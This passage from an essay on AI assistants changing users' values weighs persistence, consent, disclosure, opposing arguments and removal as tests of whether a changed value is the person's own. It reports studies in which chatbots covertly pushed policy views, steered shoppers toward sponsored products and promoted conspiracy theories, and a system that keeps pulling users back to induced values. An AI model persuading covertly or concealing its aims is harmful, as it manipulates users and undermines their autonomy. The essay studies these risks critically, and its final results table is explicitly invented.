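Persistence can be measured without deciding which self to trust, and researchers often treat a lasting change as a sign that people have internalised it. Mahjabin and Baten found that their participants' gains in humility persisted after two weeks, which they regard as consistent with more than a passing activation of the idea. Lyu and colleagues interpret lasting shifts in moral judgement as a sign of internalisation. The strength of this evidence depends on how often changes last for other reasons.

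Suppose an assistant changes the values of 100 people, and 50 of them internalise the change. A year later, 30 of those 50 still show it. If only two of the other 50 do, then 30 of the 32 lasting changes, or 94%, are internalised. But if 20 of the other 50 still show it, the share falls to 30 out of 50, or 60%. Persistence would then be weak evidence of internalisation, because half of all the changes were internalised to begin with.

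People can end up among those 20 for many reasons. Earlier experiments suggest that habits, altered surroundings and other people's expectations can all preserve a change. Past investment can too. Kanwal and Tran cite research on the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing course of action because of what they have already put into it. Someone who has bought vegetarian cookbooks and argued with family about eating meat may find it hard to go back to eating it. People also tend to prefer what they find easy, so a user who has forgotten how to cook meat may stop wanting it.

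An AI system can also make a value change last by restoring it when it starts to fade. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system that serves the values Bob holds as a conspiracy theorist would bring him back to those values whenever he drifted towards his old views.

Even perfect evidence of internalisation would not show that a value was the person's own.

Fading is just as ambiguous. Even in the more favourable version of the example, in which only two of the people who hadn't internalised the change still show it, 20 of the 68 changes that faded had been internalised. Internalised changes can fade because people forget good arguments, hear better ones or lose their resolve. The effects of human persuasion also faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' long follow-up, but that doesn't show that the debaters had imposed their views. A user who goes back to eating meat after a hard winter may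 still think vegetarianism is right and be disappointed in themselves.

Persistence becomes better evidence once researchers have removed its other possible causes. Four tests can help to do this, each with its own weaknesses.

### Consent beforehand

Of the four tests, only asking people before the influence begins records the earlier self's view while the person still holds it. It also gives people a chance to refuse.

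The main weakness of requiring people's consent before their values change is that they can't fully judge a value they don't yet hold, which follows from Paul's argument about transformative experience. Some may also refuse out of habit and miss an argument they would have valued. Requiring consent to every possible change of mind would rule out most conversations between friends.

No published trial seems to have let people accept or refuse a particular AI influence on their values, but one experiment tested giving people the information they would need for meaningful consent. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions,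 including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

Opinions moved 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the chatbot's purpose worked better than the general warnings in the writing-assistant experiments, perhaps because it told people which way the chatbot would push them.

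It is harder to say whether halving the effect was an improvement. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more, but they may have resisted good arguments as readily as bad ones. Researchers could test this by varying the accuracy of the chatbot's claims. If disclosure reduced the effect of false claims more than that of true ones, it would be helping people to judge. The remaining 6.3-point effect doesn't prove that participants agreed freely, because they had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot and the researchers measured their opinions only once, soon afterwards.

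### Disclosure of how the change came about

Christman's later test of autonomy depends on how people react when they learn how they came to hold a value. To apply it, the company would show users what the assistant had done and why, then ask whether they still endorsed the resulting value. This can reveal when users approve of a value only because they don't know how they acquired it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a similar experiment with shopping. Each of the 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one. When an AI model tried to persuade them to pick one, 61.2% did. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead,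 and 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the AI had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. That is true of everyone who kept their book, but some of them had not chosen a sponsored one. If about 35% of people in the group with the 61.2% figure kept their book, and only those with sponsored books changed their minds, then nearly a quarter of those with sponsored books did so. Participants also couldn't swap their book for the one they would have picked without the AI. Someone might keep a sponsored thriller because they valued it at more than a dollar, while still wishing they had chosen a biography.

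Another group saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning from the start, and the share who kept their book also fell by 5 points after the disclosure. These people already knew much of what was disclosed, so the fall may partly reflect how it felt to be told afterwards that a machine had been trying to influence them. That feeling is a reason to complain about the method, but it may not be a considered judgment of the book.

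People can therefore reject a sound value because its origin annoys them, or dismiss a serious deception because the new value seems obviously right. The test also works only if the disclosure is accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company can misreport a chatbot's purpose, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### The best opposing case

A user who has heard only the assistant's case against eating meat may be confident in their view because nobody has challenged it. Giving them the strongest case for eating meat shows whether they still hold the view after hearing it. It also helps correct omissions they could not have known about.

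Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, combined this test with disclosure. In their first experiment, 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The researchers then told participants who had heard the case for the theory that the AI had misled them, and these participants had a second AI conversation that rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

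This is encouraging because it means AI-induced beliefs can be corrected quickly. But the researchers can't separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the rebuttal, and they measured belief only straight afterwards. The result also shows a problem with using the best opposing case as a test. If the correction had only cancelled the first conversation, belief should have returned to its starting point. It ended lower, which suggests that the second conversation was itself persuasive.

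If people generally move towards whoever argued last, a value they give up after hearing an opposing case may have been no less their own than the one that replaces it. The company could reduce this problem by presenting equally strong cases on both sides in random order, then waiting a month before asking what the user thinks. The result would still depend too much on skill in argument, since a kind person may be unable to explain why cruelty is wrong and a fanatic can hold on to their views through every debate. Some of the best reasons for eating meat, like the taste of a grandmother's stew, also can't be conveyed in a chat.

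### Removing the influence

The fourth test is to stop the influence and give the person a real chance to return to their earlier values. It relies on what people do as well as what they say, and it can reveal a change that lasted only because the pressure continued.

The X feed experiment suggests that turning an influence off may not remove its effects. So the food company would have to clear order histories and show meat as prominently as it did before. It would also have to allow for losses outside the app, such as a favourite butcher closing.

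The same result can have different explanations. A user who starts eating meat again may have been waiting for the chance, or may have given in to temptation and regretted it. A user who stays vegetarian may be convinced or just used to it. If a user asked the assistant for a block, removing it takes away help they chose, and a relapse would show that the help was working. The company should therefore also ask users whether they are glad of what they did.

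### The four users again

For each of the four users, the tests would look something like this:

| Test | Persuaded user | Default user | Blocked user | Self-directed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Ask before the first argument | Explain the default at sign-up | Ask before blocking meat | Already asked for help, but confirm the methods |
| Disclosure | Show any evidence the assistant left out | Reveal why plant-based meals came first | Explain that cravings may fade when meat is unavailable | Point out any advice that went beyond the request |
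| Opposing case | Present the best arguments on both sides | The same | The same | The same |
| Removal | Stop the arguments | Restore the old menu and clear the order history | Lift the block | Pause the reminders, if the user agrees |

The tests may give conflicting results. Suppose the persuaded user had said at the start, "Please don't lecture me about meat", and the assistant lectured them anyway. A year later, the user has read the evidence the assistant left out, heard the case for eating meat, gone six months without a reminder, and still thinks that killing animals for food is wrong.

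The user can be right both to refuse the change beforehand and to approve of it afterwards. Because the user refused, the company should not have tried to change the value. But the user's later, informed approval is better evidence than the refusal about whether anyone should now change it back. Reversing the value against the user's present wishes would be another value change without consent.

This division could encourage companies to act first and point to satisfied users later. To prevent that, the company should be penalised for ignoring the refusal, however grateful the user has become, and the user's new value should be left alone. The blocked user's approval needs more caution, and the company should not treat it as endorsement until that user has had a real chance to eat meat again.

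If the default user passes every test except consent, the case against the company is weaker, because the user could have ordered meat with one extra tap. The self-directed user has the strongest claim to the new value, but the other tests still apply, because this user may have asked for help with one vegetarian dinner a week and ended up with a moral conviction they never requested.

### An experiment on persistence and endorsement

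The food company could measure both outcomes in one randomised experiment:

1. Ask everyone to rate their present life and a life without meat, and to say whether they would welcome coming to care more about animals.
2. For three months, give one group honest arguments, a second group one-sided arguments, a third a plant-based default, and a fourth unrelated conversations.
3. Stop all the influences, restore the old menu and clear the order histories.
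4. Six months later, tell a random half of each group exactly what the company did. Independently of this, give a random half the best arguments on both sides.
5. At one year, record what people eat inside and outside the app, repeat the ratings, and ask whether they would keep or undo any change in their values.

Suppose these were the results at one year, in percentages of each group:

| Group | Avoids meat, glad to | Avoids meat, would rather not | Eats meat, wishes they didn't | Eats meat, content |
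|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest arguments | 30 | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Plant-based default | 18 | 17 | 10 | 55 |
| Unrelated conversations | 10 | 5 | 10 | 75 |

In these invented results, both the arguments and the default raised the share of people avoiding meat from 15% to 35%, so a study that measured only persistence would find them equally successful. But all of the arguments' increase came from people who were glad to avoid meat, while 12 points of the default's 20-point increase came from people who would rather have eaten it. The arguments also doubled the share who ate meat but wished they didn't. A behavioural study would count those people as failures, although many of them may have changed their values. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the share glad to avoid meat (30% with the arguments, 18% with the default), the company would need about 200 people still answering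 in each group.

The group that heard one-sided arguments would help to check how informative endorsement is. Suppose its members learned what the assistant had hidden and still approved of their new values as often as people who heard honest arguments. They may have reconsidered the evidence and reached the same conclusion, or the change in values itself may have caused them to approve. Comparing people who also heard both sides with those who didn't would help to separate these explanations. The ratings from the start would help too, since approval would be less informative if it were equally common among people who had welcomed the change and people who had dreaded it.

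Ethical rules would make the experiment less realistic. Participants would have to know that an assistant might try to change their values, and people who agree to that are probably more open to change than the average user. The users who would object most strongly to this would be the least likely to sign up.
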